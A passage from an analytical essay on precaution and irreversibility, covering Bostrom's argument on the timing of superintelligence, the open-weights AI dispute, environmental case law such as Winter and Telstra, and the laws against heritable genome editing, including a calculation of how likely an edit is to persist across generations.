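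*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI far more capable than any human. It likens developing such AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. Suppose the disease kills 5% of patients a year, and surgeons expect to cut the operation's death rate from 20% to 10% within a year. A patient who has surgery now has an 80% chance of survival, while one who waits a year has a 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% chance of surviving both the wait and the operation. If a second year of progress would only cut the death rate from 10% to 8%, waiting again would give a 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% chance, against 90% for going ahead. Waiting makes sense as long as it reduces the risk of acting by more than the delay adds.

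Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, but his calculation considers only the interests of people who already exist. If extinction also counts as a loss to all the generations that would have followed, a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay. In a version of the paper posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that a final judgement would have to include other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The surgical comparison also assumes that whoever takes the risk gets the benefit. Someone who publishes a dangerous file exposes strangers who, unlike a surgical patient, have not consented to the risk and may gain nothing from it.

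### Moratoria that do not end

The asymmetry also depends on a parliament being able to lift a moratorium, which is less certain than it sounds. In November 2018 news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited human embryos and that twins had been born from them. The following March, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 co-authors proposed in *Nature* that countries should declare they would not allow heritable genome editing for five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave notice, took part in an international discussion and found broad agreement among its own people.

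Macintosh, an American law professor, answered in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium* that temporary bans tend to last, and cited two clauses that the US Congress attaches to its annual spending laws. One, first passed after scientists edited human embryos in 2015, stops the FDA from acknowledging applications for clinical trials of heritable editing. In 2019 Democrats on a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee put it back. The other, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, bars the federal health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos, and had by then lasted more than twenty years.

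Both clauses lapse unless Congress renews them, so an expiry date does not guarantee that a ban will end. Macintosh blames status quo bias, people's inclination to resist change. But a law's long life does not prove bias, since a majority may have continued to think the law was right. Still, the less likely anyone is to lift a moratorium, the less the option to lift it is worth. In the numerical example, releasing now becomes the better choice if the chance that the moratorium would remain after research had shown the release to be safe is more than one in nine. If delay would not reduce the benefit, the chance would have to be more than five in nine.

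Macintosh's second objection is that a moratorium discourages the research that might end it. Even if laboratory work stays legal, scientists may avoid a field that the authorities have condemned. Investors may not pay for experiments if the resulting treatment would need a social consensus that nobody knows how to measure. This is a serious problem for defending a moratorium on the ground of option value, because option value depends on learning. Governments could fund the research themselves, but the US National Institutes of Health had already refused to pay for editing human embryos.

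Few people would need the technology. Many couples at risk of passing on a disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. That is impossible if, for example, both partners carry two copies of a recessive disease gene, because every embryo will be affected. Such couples can adopt or use donated eggs or sperm, as supporters of the moratorium point out, but neither gives them a child genetically related to both. A five-year delay may permanently deny that chance to couples who are nearly too old to have children.

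Macintosh also fears that a ban would stigmatise edited children who already exist or are born despite it. Some parents will travel to countries that allow editing or use a black market, and their children will grow up under a law implying that they should not exist. If legislators justify the ban by saying that edited children would have unfair advantages, they present the children themselves as the problem. She thinks a law against incest does this less, because it also rests on objections to the adults' conduct.

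Little evidence exists on this point because very few such children exist and the public does not know who they are. In a 2018 American poll, 71% of respondents favoured editing embryos to prevent an incurable or fatal disease, while 69% opposed it for traits such as intelligence. This suggests any stigma would depend heavily on the kind of edit. A legislature could reduce the danger of stigma by basing its ban on the risks of the procedure.

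Macintosh's alternative is less permissive than her criticism suggests. Regulators would judge heritable editing only on safety and efficacy, without separating treatment from enhancement, and would allow no pregnancy until it was safe for mother and child. For now, her rule and a moratorium would forbid the same pregnancies. Under her rule, good enough evidence would end the prohibition, whereas the *Nature* proposal also requires public agreement.

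### The dispute over open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July 2026 posted by Microsoft, makes a similar argument about the losses caused by refusal. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition. They argue that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without paying top prices, and prevent customers from being locked in to one supplier. Closed models, they add, can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and relying on only a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is close to the opposite of precaution.

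Some of these losses are temporary, since a company that overpays for a year can switch suppliers later. Dependence that builds up over many years is harder to undo, and it is the main concern of AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their most important tools from a handful of companies. It proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures, such as checks by sellers of synthetic DNA or fertiliser, could not reduce.

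According to the essay, regulators also should not restrict a technology because of projected harms they have little confidence in. Taleb and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that distrust of a forecast is a reason for more caution. Which view is right depends on whether society could recover from the worst case. If it could, an unreliable forecast is a poor reason to give up large benefits, but if it could not, the disaster might happen before a reliable forecast is available.

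The essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2025 could argue at the time that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. Buytaert, who also favours openness, was less reassuring eleven months later. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a written justification for going ahead. Much of the remaining disagreement with Amodei is therefore about what should happen after an evaluation gives a worrying or unclear result.

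Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but rejects its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case, as the American Covid-19 vaccine programme showed. The letter's argument is more convincing for cybersecurity, where defenders can often release a software fix within days of finding a flaw. Amodei says only that the biological case is at least as likely as the letter's assumption, and that tests should settle it.

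Both sides also have money at stake. The Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) links the signatures to business interests in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and plans to invest $26 billion in developing such models over five years. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power to people who use open models. The investment firms among the signatories back startups that cannot afford to train large models. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depended on charging for closed models.

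OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the 25 original signatories, and Constantin (2026) observes in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that they would have gained most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei admits that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models would protect those models' American competitors, but says this was never his goal. Mandatory testing could have a similar effect. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy may protect them from competition without making anyone safer. Exempting less capable models would only partly remove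 this danger. These commercial interests don't settle whose arguments are right, but they are a good reason not to let companies on either side run the tests.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of prohibition, of permission in stages and of weighing losses on both sides disagree partly about values, such as how much future generations count. Much of the rest of their disagreement depends on facts, including what the law already requires. If courts and treaties allow bans on credible evidence alone, Buytaert's demand for clear evidence would depart from practice. If they usually require more, supporters of prohibition are proposing the change.

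Whether anyone can recall the act matters most to permission in stages, which works well only if the early steps are reversible and informative. The amount of harm an act adds is central to Buytaert's first question and to the AI Frontiers essay, because banning something that adds little danger gives up its benefits for little gain in safety. A ban that nobody can enforce has a similar defect, because law-abiding people give up the technology while the people who most worry the legislature may keep using it.

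The conduct of other countries affects all three views. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, a national ban or test loses much of its value. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

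## What environmental law does with irreversible threats

Environmental law rarely bans an act merely because it is irreversible. More often, irreversibility requires officials to disclose information, helps persuade a judge to halt a project temporarily, or shifts the burden of proof to a developer. Governments have agreed to some outright bans, including those on mining in Antarctica and dumping waste at sea, but the texts of both base the ban on other grounds.

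### Principle 15, phrase by phrase

The most widely accepted statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, take the word "threats" to exclude mere speculation. Because the damage need only be "serious or irreversible", a government can invoke the principle against serious but reversible damage, such as a large oil spill that the sea will break down within twenty years, and, on a literal reading, against a small permanent change. Garnett and Parsons misquote the phrase as "serious and irreversible",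 which would exclude both cases.

The Rio text narrowed the precautionary principle by limiting it to damage that was serious or irreversible. Applegate compares it with earlier texts from northern Europe, where governments had promised precaution against "possibly damaging effects" on the North Sea in 1987 and against any "damage or harmful effects" in a Nordic declaration of 1989. Applegate sees the change as one step in a gradual taming of the principle "from a tiger to a housecat". Irreversibility therefore entered the Rio text as part of the threshold for applying the principle, not as a reason for harsher measures.

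The term "cost-effective" in Principle 15 is another limit, and Applegate finds no such reference to costs in the early conventions. A ban can be cost-effective, but that is hard to defend if a chimney filter would prevent the same damage for less money. Under Principle 15, states are also to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so a poor country may do less than a rich one.

*Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter on precaution in international law, calls the Declaration's wording a triple negative, ending with "postponing". Governments may not use a lack of certainty as a reason for not acting yet. On its face, the wording still lets them give other reasons, such as the cost to the economy or the loss of jobs. The Declaration is also not a treaty, although several later treaties have adopted its wording.

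The chapter nevertheless argues that Principle 15 creates a duty. Forbidding governments to delay protective action makes sense only if they ought to take it, and nearly all versions of the principle use words such as "shall" and "must". In the chapter's account of customary law, states have a right to act when they have reasonable grounds to fear significant harm, and an obligation to act when the harm may be serious or irreversible. This reading gives irreversibility a larger role, but a duty to act does not by itself require a ban. Applegate accepts that bans are sometimes appropriate but finds no version of the principle that demands one. He also finds none that expressly requires restrictions until the person creating a risk has proved the activity safe, and Principle 15 does not mention the burden of proof.

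### Disclosure before the decision

The US National Environmental Policy Act only requires disclosure, and Congress narrowed that duty in June 2023. Before a major action, a federal agency must publish a detailed statement, which used to cover irreversible commitments of any resources. Under the provisions that begin with the U.S. Congress' *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*, the agency now has to list only irreversible commitments of "Federal resources". On a literal reading, an agency that approves a mine on private land may leave the owner's ore out of that list, although it must still describe the mine's foreseeable effects on the environment.

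The same amendment limited the required analysis to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. That standard suits precaution poorly, because the dangers that most call for precaution are often those nobody can yet foresee clearly. Congress also required agencies considering no action to analyse the environmental damage that inaction would cause. An agency deciding whether to approve a wind farm, for instance, would have to consider the pollution from the power stations that would otherwise keep running. This requirement puts into statute part of Sunstein's argument that refusing permission can also do harm.

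### Halting a project in court

An injunction, unlike disclosure, can halt a project. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected some lower courts' practice of presuming irreparable harm whenever an agency neglected its environmental review.

Alaskan villages asked for a halt to oil exploration in the Bering Sea, arguing that the Interior Department had leased the area without properly considering the effect on their hunting and fishing. The Supreme Court accepted that environmental injury "is often permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable", and that money can seldom make up for it. If such an injury is sufficiently likely, it said, the balance of harms will usually favour an injunction. But the trial judge had found that exploration would not significantly restrict the villagers' hunting and fishing. The Court weighed that unlikely injury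 against the roughly $70 million the oil companies had committed to that summer's work, which they could never have recovered if exploration had stopped.

The law also divided offshore drilling into four stages, with official review along the way. The Interior Department estimated a 13% chance that one of the two areas would ever reach the production stage, and it would have had to approve a further plan before production began. Allowing exploration therefore did not commit anyone to the more dangerous production stage, and permission in stages works best in such cases.

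The U.S. Supreme Court made injunctions harder to obtain in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups wanted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, because the sound can injure whales and dolphins. The appeals court calculated from the Navy's own figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and disturb their behaviour 170,000 times. The Navy replied that it had trained there for forty years without a documented sonar injury.

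The appeals court had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal case only had to show that irreparable harm was possible, but the Supreme Court required the harm to be likely. It added that even likely harm to the animals would not justify the two disputed restrictions, because the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed that harm. Four milder restrictions stayed in force because the Navy had not challenged them.

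Requiring that harm be likely can lead to a different decision than weighing expected losses. Suppose that a project has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000, and that delaying it would cause a loss of 20. The expected loss from going ahead is 50, so delay is the better choice, but a judge who applies *Winter* strictly would refuse the injunction because the harm is unlikely. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale, which would reduce this problem for plaintiffs with very strong legal cases because they could succeed with a lower probability of harm.

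The majority was precautionary about military risk. The Navy could have asked the trial judge to relax the restrictions if they prevented proper training, but the justices did not want it to wait until that happened, because by then "it may be too late". They acted on the officers' predictions before there was proof, much as the environmental groups had asked them to act on predictions of harm to the whales.

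A decision can also become irreversible in practice before anyone has damaged anything. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a case about a planned cargo port in Maine, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that approving a project without proper study puts the environment at risk because the project becomes harder to stop later. By the time a court orders the missing study, a builder may have signed contracts and poured concrete, and officials may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The First Circuit considered this consistent with *Gambell* because it told trial courts to take the risk into account without presuming harm.

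Judges still disagree about what "irreparable" means. In *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, Boudreaux criticises courts that treat it as another word for "significant". He prefers the older rule, under which a court asked whether money would be an adequate remedy. Under that rule, a modest loss can be irreparable if money cannot compensate for it, while a very large commercial loss may not be.

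### Making the developer prove safety

An Australian case shows how a threat of irreversible damage can shift the burden of proof. The telephone company Telstra wanted to build a mobile phone base station in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor reception. Residents feared that its radiation would harm their health, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales (2006), whose chief judge, Brian Preston, used the case to set out how the precautionary principle should work.

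Preston held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage. The developer then has to show that the threat does not exist or is negligible. If the developer fails, the authority must make its decision on the assumption that the damage will occur.

Preston listed reversibility among the factors for judging how serious a threat is, along with the threat's scale, its duration and how easily people could manage it. He would ask whether anyone can reverse the damage, how long that would take, and how difficult and expensive it would be. Like Sunstein, he treats irreversibility as a matter of degree.

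Even after the burden of proof shifts, the assumed damage is only one consideration among others. The authority's response must be proportionate, becoming stricter as the possible damage and the uncertainty grow. Preston rejected the aim of reducing risk to zero. He favoured leaving a margin for error, for example by letting a development expand in steps while someone monitors its effects. The authority may refuse a development completely, but refusal is not automatic. In 2007 the same court approved a wind farm and used the precautionary principle to justify conditions protecting local plants.

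The council lost because the first condition was not met. The station's emissions complied with the public safety standard, and nobody had produced evidence from which the court could infer harm to health. Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, stress that the threat needs a basis in objective scientific evidence. The burden of proof therefore never shifted to Telstra, and it received permission subject to conditions. If the residents' fear had been enough to shift the burden, anyone who was sufficiently worried could have made Telstra prove that the station would cause no harm.

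### How much evidence a precautionary ban needs

European judges have upheld a ban based on incomplete evidence, but they still require some evidence of risk. In December 1998 the governments of the European Union withdrew permission for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. They feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. Pfizer, the only producer, sued, pointing out that the EU's own scientific advisers had not found an immediate risk to public health.

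The EU's Court of First Instance ruled against the company in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that authorities may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified, but may act on an unproven risk if the data available at the time adequately support it. They may also depart from their advisers' opinion, provided they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. In *Alpharma*, decided the same day, the court added that the precautionary principle may even require an authority to act before any harm is apparent. *Third Leg of the Tripod* quotes this passage.

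In *Pfizer*, the court upheld a precautionary ban imposed on an antibiotic before anyone had proved that it harmed people. But the judges' test concerned the quality of the evidence and would be the same for a reversible danger to health.

World trade law leaves less room for precaution. Ferri, in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, recalls that the United States and Canada successfully challenged the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The relevant agreement lets a country restrict imports provisionally when the science is insufficient, but the country must look for the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. These conditions are close to those under which option value justifies a moratorium.

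Garnett and Parsons examined whether European authorities apply precaution consistently. They searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and found 40 directives, 32 regulations, 41 regulatory decisions and 109 court judgments. From these they selected 15 cases: four directives, four regulations, three decisions and four judgments. They rated the precaution in each case from weak to strong, according to how severe the feared harm was, how much evidence the authorities required, and what action the authorities took.

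| Strength of precaution | Laws (8) | Decisions and judgments (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, or moderate to strong | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0 |
| Weak, or weak to moderate | 2 | 6 |

The laws varied widely. Some, including the directive on releasing genetically modified organisms, required producers to prove safety, while others restricted a product only on firm evidence of harm. Decisions and judgments were more consistent, partly because judges follow precedent. They usually required plausible evidence. The European Court of Justice, for example, rejected a Dutch rule that kept vitamin-enriched breakfast cereals off the market unless the population needed the added nutrients.

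The strongest precaution among the decisions and judgments came in the mad cow disease case. In 1998, the Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports, although there was no direct evidence that the cattle disease had caused the human deaths. *Precaution in World Trade Law* (Gehring and Cordonier Segger, 2003) states the general rule that even a minimal risk can trigger precaution if something as important as human life is at stake. Garnett and Parsons likewise found that authorities tended to require less evidence when the threat to human health was severe. They did not rate reversibility separately, so their results cannot show whether it had its own effect.

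They also chose the cases by judgement instead of at random, so their sample cannot show how common each approach is. They considered only rulings in disputes between member states and the EU, which excluded *Pfizer*, where a company challenged an EU ban and lost. One entry also seems misclassified. They list a 2008 decision on antimicrobial treatments for poultry carcasses as the rejection of a ban, but the governments had rejected a proposal to permit the treatments. The pesticide and seed company Syngenta, which has an interest in how strictly regulators apply precaution, paid for the research. Still, the finding that courts have been clearer than legislators fits Ferri's account, in which judgments discuss the principle in much more detail than legislation does.

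### Irreversible damage before the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has considered whether the danger of lasting environmental damage allows a country to abandon a project it agreed to build. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and later abandoned its part, citing threats to wetlands and to Budapest's drinking water. It argued that ecological necessity excused the breach.

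In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) the judges accepted that a country's environment can be an essential interest, but they rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. Necessity requires a grave and imminent peril that cannot be averted any other way, and fear of a possible danger is not enough. The judges found that the dangers Hungary described were still uncertain and that it had other options, such as treating the river water before people drank it.

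In its best-known remark on the subject, the court said in the same judgment that environmental protection requires vigilance and prevention because of the "often irreversible character of damage to the environment" and the limits of reparation. It used this to explain why both countries had to apply current environmental standards. It told them to look afresh at the effects of the power plant and negotiate a solution, but did not order anyone to shut the plant down.

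In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an authoritative but non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary law requires every state to meet a stringent standard of care in preventing significant harm to the climate. How much a state must do depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, and scientific uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage does not excuse delay. A state may break the law by failing to take appropriate action on emissions, and granting exploration licences or subsidies for fossil fuels can be part of such a failure, though the court did not declare fossil fuels themselves unlawful. A threat of lasting damage thus raises the standard of care, but governments keep some choice about how to meet it.

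### The Antarctic and dumping bans

Two treaties go further and prohibit an activity by default. In 1988 the countries that run the Antarctic Treaty system agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to join it the following year, after oil spills from the *Bahía Paraíso* off the Antarctic Peninsula and the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska had strengthened public opposition. The convention never took effect. In 1991 the governments instead signed the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all Antarctic mineral activity except scientific research.

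The article that bans mining in Antarctica is a single sentence and gives no reasons. Other articles designate Antarctica as a natural reserve "devoted to peace and science" and protect its wilderness, its beauty and its value for research. Fear of lasting damage probably influenced the negotiators, since polar ecosystems recover slowly. But nobody was mining there, so the ban closed no business, and it avoided a quarrel over who owned the minerals. For these reasons, it is a poor precedent for banning a technology that people already use.

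Like Sunstein's Ulysses, the negotiators of the Antarctic mining ban also made their own commitment hard to escape. The states with voting rights can change the ban at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review it, but the ban stays until binding rules on mining are in force.

A 1972 convention banned or restricted the dumping of listed wastes at sea and allowed the rest with a permit. The London Protocol of 1996 reversed this rule by banning the dumping of everything except a short list of materials, such as dredged sediment, fish waste and old ships, which still need a permit. Officials must refuse the permit if the owner could reuse, recycle or treat the waste without undue risk or disproportionate cost.

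The London Protocol's article on precaution requires governments to act when they have reason to believe that waste is "likely to cause harm", even without conclusive proof of cause and effect. The harm need not be irreversible or even serious. The Protocol could easily have relied on irreversibility, since waste on the deep sea floor is often impossible to recover in practice. It imposes a ban even though its trigger is less demanding than that of Principle 15, which requires no ban.

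In his survey, Applegate notes that strong versions of precaution tend to appear in agreements among similar countries and in agreements about activities that most governments already dislike. One example is the Bamako Convention of 1991, in which African states banned imports of hazardous waste. Its precautionary clause covers substances that merely "may cause" harm. Dumping waste at sea has few defenders, and the waste can usually go somewhere else. This suggests that governments' attitudes and the available alternatives explain these bans better than the permanence of the damage does.

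### What would show that irreversibility is enough

To show that irreversibility alone can justify a ban, someone would have to find a law that bans something irreversible without strong evidence of grave harm. One example would be a law that banned a permanent act but allowed a reversible one, even though both threatened equally grave harm and the evidence was equally strong for each. A ban on permanent changes that nobody had reason to think harmful would be an even clearer example.

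The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 comes fairly close to a precautionary ban based on irreversibility. It contains what the Supreme Court called a "flat ban" on destroying the critical habitat of endangered species. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the court applied it to stop the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Extinction is irreversible in the strictest sense, and the judges refused to weigh it against the money already spent on the dam. But the parties agreed that the dam would destroy the fish's critical habitat, so the law was preventing a known harm, not an uncertain one. Congress exempted the dam from the Act in 1979. The snail darter survived in other rivers, and the government removed it from the list of threatened species in 2022.

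In *Winter*, the judges considered it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". The case leaves open whether a court could stop such an activity only because its effects might be permanent, without evidence that they would be grave. A European court that followed *Pfizer*, or an Australian one that followed *Telstra*, would probably refuse to do so on the ground of irreversibility alone.

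## Why most countries ban heritable genome editing

Many governments banned heritable genome editing before anyone had tried it. The main treaty against it dates from 1997, fifteen years before scientists learned to use CRISPR, the tool that made changing a chosen stretch of DNA cheap and fairly easy. The wording of the laws, and one large exception to them, suggest that other reasons matter more than irreversibility, even though edits that can pass from parent to child indefinitely would be a likely case for a ban on that ground alone.

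### What the laws forbid

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention is the only binding treaty on heritable genome editing. Article 13 allows people to modify a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. It prohibits doing so with the aim of introducing "any modification in the genome of any descendants", even for fatal diseases.

The word "aim" limits Article 13's ban to deliberate changes. Some cancer treatments can damage the DNA in a patient's sperm or eggs, and the Council of Europe's official commentary explains that the article does not rule them out. A child could inherit such an accidental mutation just as permanently as a deliberate edit. The drafters were therefore trying to stop people from choosing their descendants' genes, and they accepted that some permanent changes would happen anyway.

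The Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 between November 2020 and June 2022. It decided that neither the science nor the ethical issues justified a change, according to *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022). It also clarified that scientists may edit embryos, eggs and sperm for research if an ethics or regulatory body approves, but nobody may use them to start a pregnancy. By late 2022, 29 countries had ratified the convention, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line*. Germany and the United Kingdom have not, but both have national bans, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*.

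UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) is not binding and is milder than Oviedo. Under Article 11, states should not permit practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning. Germline interventions, meaning changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, appear only in Article 24, which gives a UNESCO committee the task of identifying practices that could be contrary to dignity. The stricter treatment of cloning suggests that permanence was not the main worry, because a clone carries genes that somebody already has, whereas an edit might add new ones to the human gene pool.

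In the UK, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, amended in 2008, lets a clinic place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, which excludes any embryo whose DNA has been altered. Breaking this rule can bring ten years in prison. The Act never mentions germline editing by name, as Foong notes in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a summary of a 2025 lecture by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, but the definition still covers it. Researchers may edit embryos under licence, but they must destroy them within 14 days.

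The United States has no federal law that makes heritable editing a crime, and relies instead on the FDA spending clause that Macintosh criticised. Normally a company that wants to test a treatment on people applies to the FDA, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Under the version of the clause in the House of Representatives' 2027 spending bill, the FDA may not spend money on receiving an application that involves an embryo with a deliberate heritable change, and no such application may take effect (FDA Law Blog, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The clause is not new. A summary by the Congressional Western Caucus, a group of House members, lists it as a provision the bill retains, although the blog suggests it may be a step towards tighter limits. The House narrowly passed the bill in June 2026 (Heller, 2026, *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with ‘modest’ cuts*).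 The FDA cannot consider safety evidence for heritable editing while the clause is in force, however good that evidence becomes.

### He Jiankui and the Chinese offence

In 2018 China had rules against heritable editing but no statute. He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, used CRISPR to edit embryos whose fathers had HIV. He aimed to disable CCR5, a gene the virus usually needs to enter cells. In November he announced the birth of twin girls, and a court later revealed a third child. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child by washing the sperm before fertilisation. More than 300 Chinese scientists signed a letter denouncing the experiment (Cook, *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*).

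In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Cook cites the journalist Shao Bowen, who thought the conviction stretched the law because He had broken only ministry regulations from 2003. China's legislature then created a specific offence, which took effect in March 2021. It covers implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The most serious cases carry up to seven years in prison. Like UNESCO's declaration, the offence covers cloning as well as editing, which a concern about permanent changes to the gene pool would not explain.

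He told the New York Times in January 2026 that all three children were healthy, but Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently evaluated them. The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that some people nevertheless see the births as showing that embryo editing is safe. Three healthy children would be very weak evidence of safety, because even if editing seriously harmed half of all edited children, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three escaped harm.

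### How many countries have a ban

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these 96 countries, 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permits it. The policies of the other 21 are unclear or don't address the question.

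"Most countries" therefore means most of those surveyed, and the survey left out almost half of the world's nearly 200 countries. It also counted guidelines, professional codes and treaties along with legislation, so a country could count as prohibiting the practice without having any penalty for it. Replying to a critic in *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained that they had classified countries by the wording of their policies and had not tried to predict how courts would apply them. He's trial shows how much a court's reading can matter. Baylis had co-signed the 2019 call for a moratorium, and Darnovsky and Hasson worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. Their involvement in the debate is no reason to doubt the count, since the researchers published the passages they relied on.

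Far fewer countries restrict laboratory work. In the survey reported in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 23 countries prohibit editing embryos, eggs or sperm without starting a pregnancy, 11 explicitly permit it, 6 have unclear policies and 56 have no policy.

Since the survey, China has added its criminal offence and the Council of Europe has confirmed its ban. South Africa may have become more permissive. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines set conditions for research on heritable editing, but commentators disagreed about whether this amounted to permission and whether the country's health statute forbade the practice anyway.

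### The stated reasons

The first international summit on human genome editing met in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers' statement, reproduced by the Innovative Genomics Institute, lists most of the usual reasons for caution. Some concern safety. An editing tool may change the wrong piece of DNA or reach only some of an embryo's cells, and scientists can hardly predict how an edit will interact with other genes and with different environments. The statement also cites duties to future generations and the permanence of alterations, which "would be difficult to remove" once they were in the human population and would not stay within one country. The remaining concerns are that enhancements could increase inequality or serve coercion, and whether it is moral to alter human evolution deliberately.

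Permanence is one of six points here, and the organisers did not make it a condition for going ahead. According to the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they called clinical use irresponsible unless research had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. A safe edit is still heritable, so an organiser who thought permanence decisive could not have accepted those conditions. In their argument, permanence makes mistakes worse and so raises the standard of proof. Other bodies were similarly conditional. Most of the statements reviewed in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* opposed heritable editing "at the current time".

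Dignity and eugenics are more prominent in the treaties. The Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* explains Article 13 as a response to concerns about enhancement and "possible misuse and abuses". The official commentary names a more specific fear, the deliberate production of individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics. This is a good reason to forbid enhancement, but Article 13 also forbids removing a gene that would kill a child. Defending that requires believing either that choosing a descendant's genes is wrong whatever the purpose, or that a medical exception would gradually expand.

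Lack of consent is a frequent objection in the academic literature. *Bioethical issues in genome editing by CRISPR-Cas9 technology* asks who could give informed consent for an edited child, and how anyone could inform them precisely when the risks are unknown. Parents already consent to experimental treatment for babies, so the child's inability to consent can't be the whole problem. The objection here depends on the edit lasting, because the risk then extends to grandchildren and their children, whom the parents do not represent.

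### How long an edit would last

An edit is permanent for the person born with it, because it is present in most or all of the body's cells and no treatment can reverse it in every cell.

Whether it would last in the population is much less certain. People have two copies of most genes and pass one of them to each child, so a person with an edit in one copy passes it on with a probability of one half. Suppose that the edit makes no difference to health, and that every carrier has exactly two children. The chance that neither child inherits it is 1/4. In later generations, a child fails to continue the line either by not inheriting the edit or by inheriting it and having a line that itself dies out. If qₙ is the probability that no carriers are left after n generations, then

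qₙ₊₁ = ((1 + qₙ) / 2)², starting from q₀ = 0

| Generations | Years, at 25 per generation | Chance that the edit has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25% |
| 3 | 75 | 48% |
| 5 | 125 | 60% |
| 10 | 250 | 74% |
| 20 | 500 | 85% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 91% |

A neutral edit in one family is more likely than not to vanish within five generations, even if no one removes it. Real families vary in size, which speeds up the loss. If the number of children varies at random around an average of two, the edit has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations.

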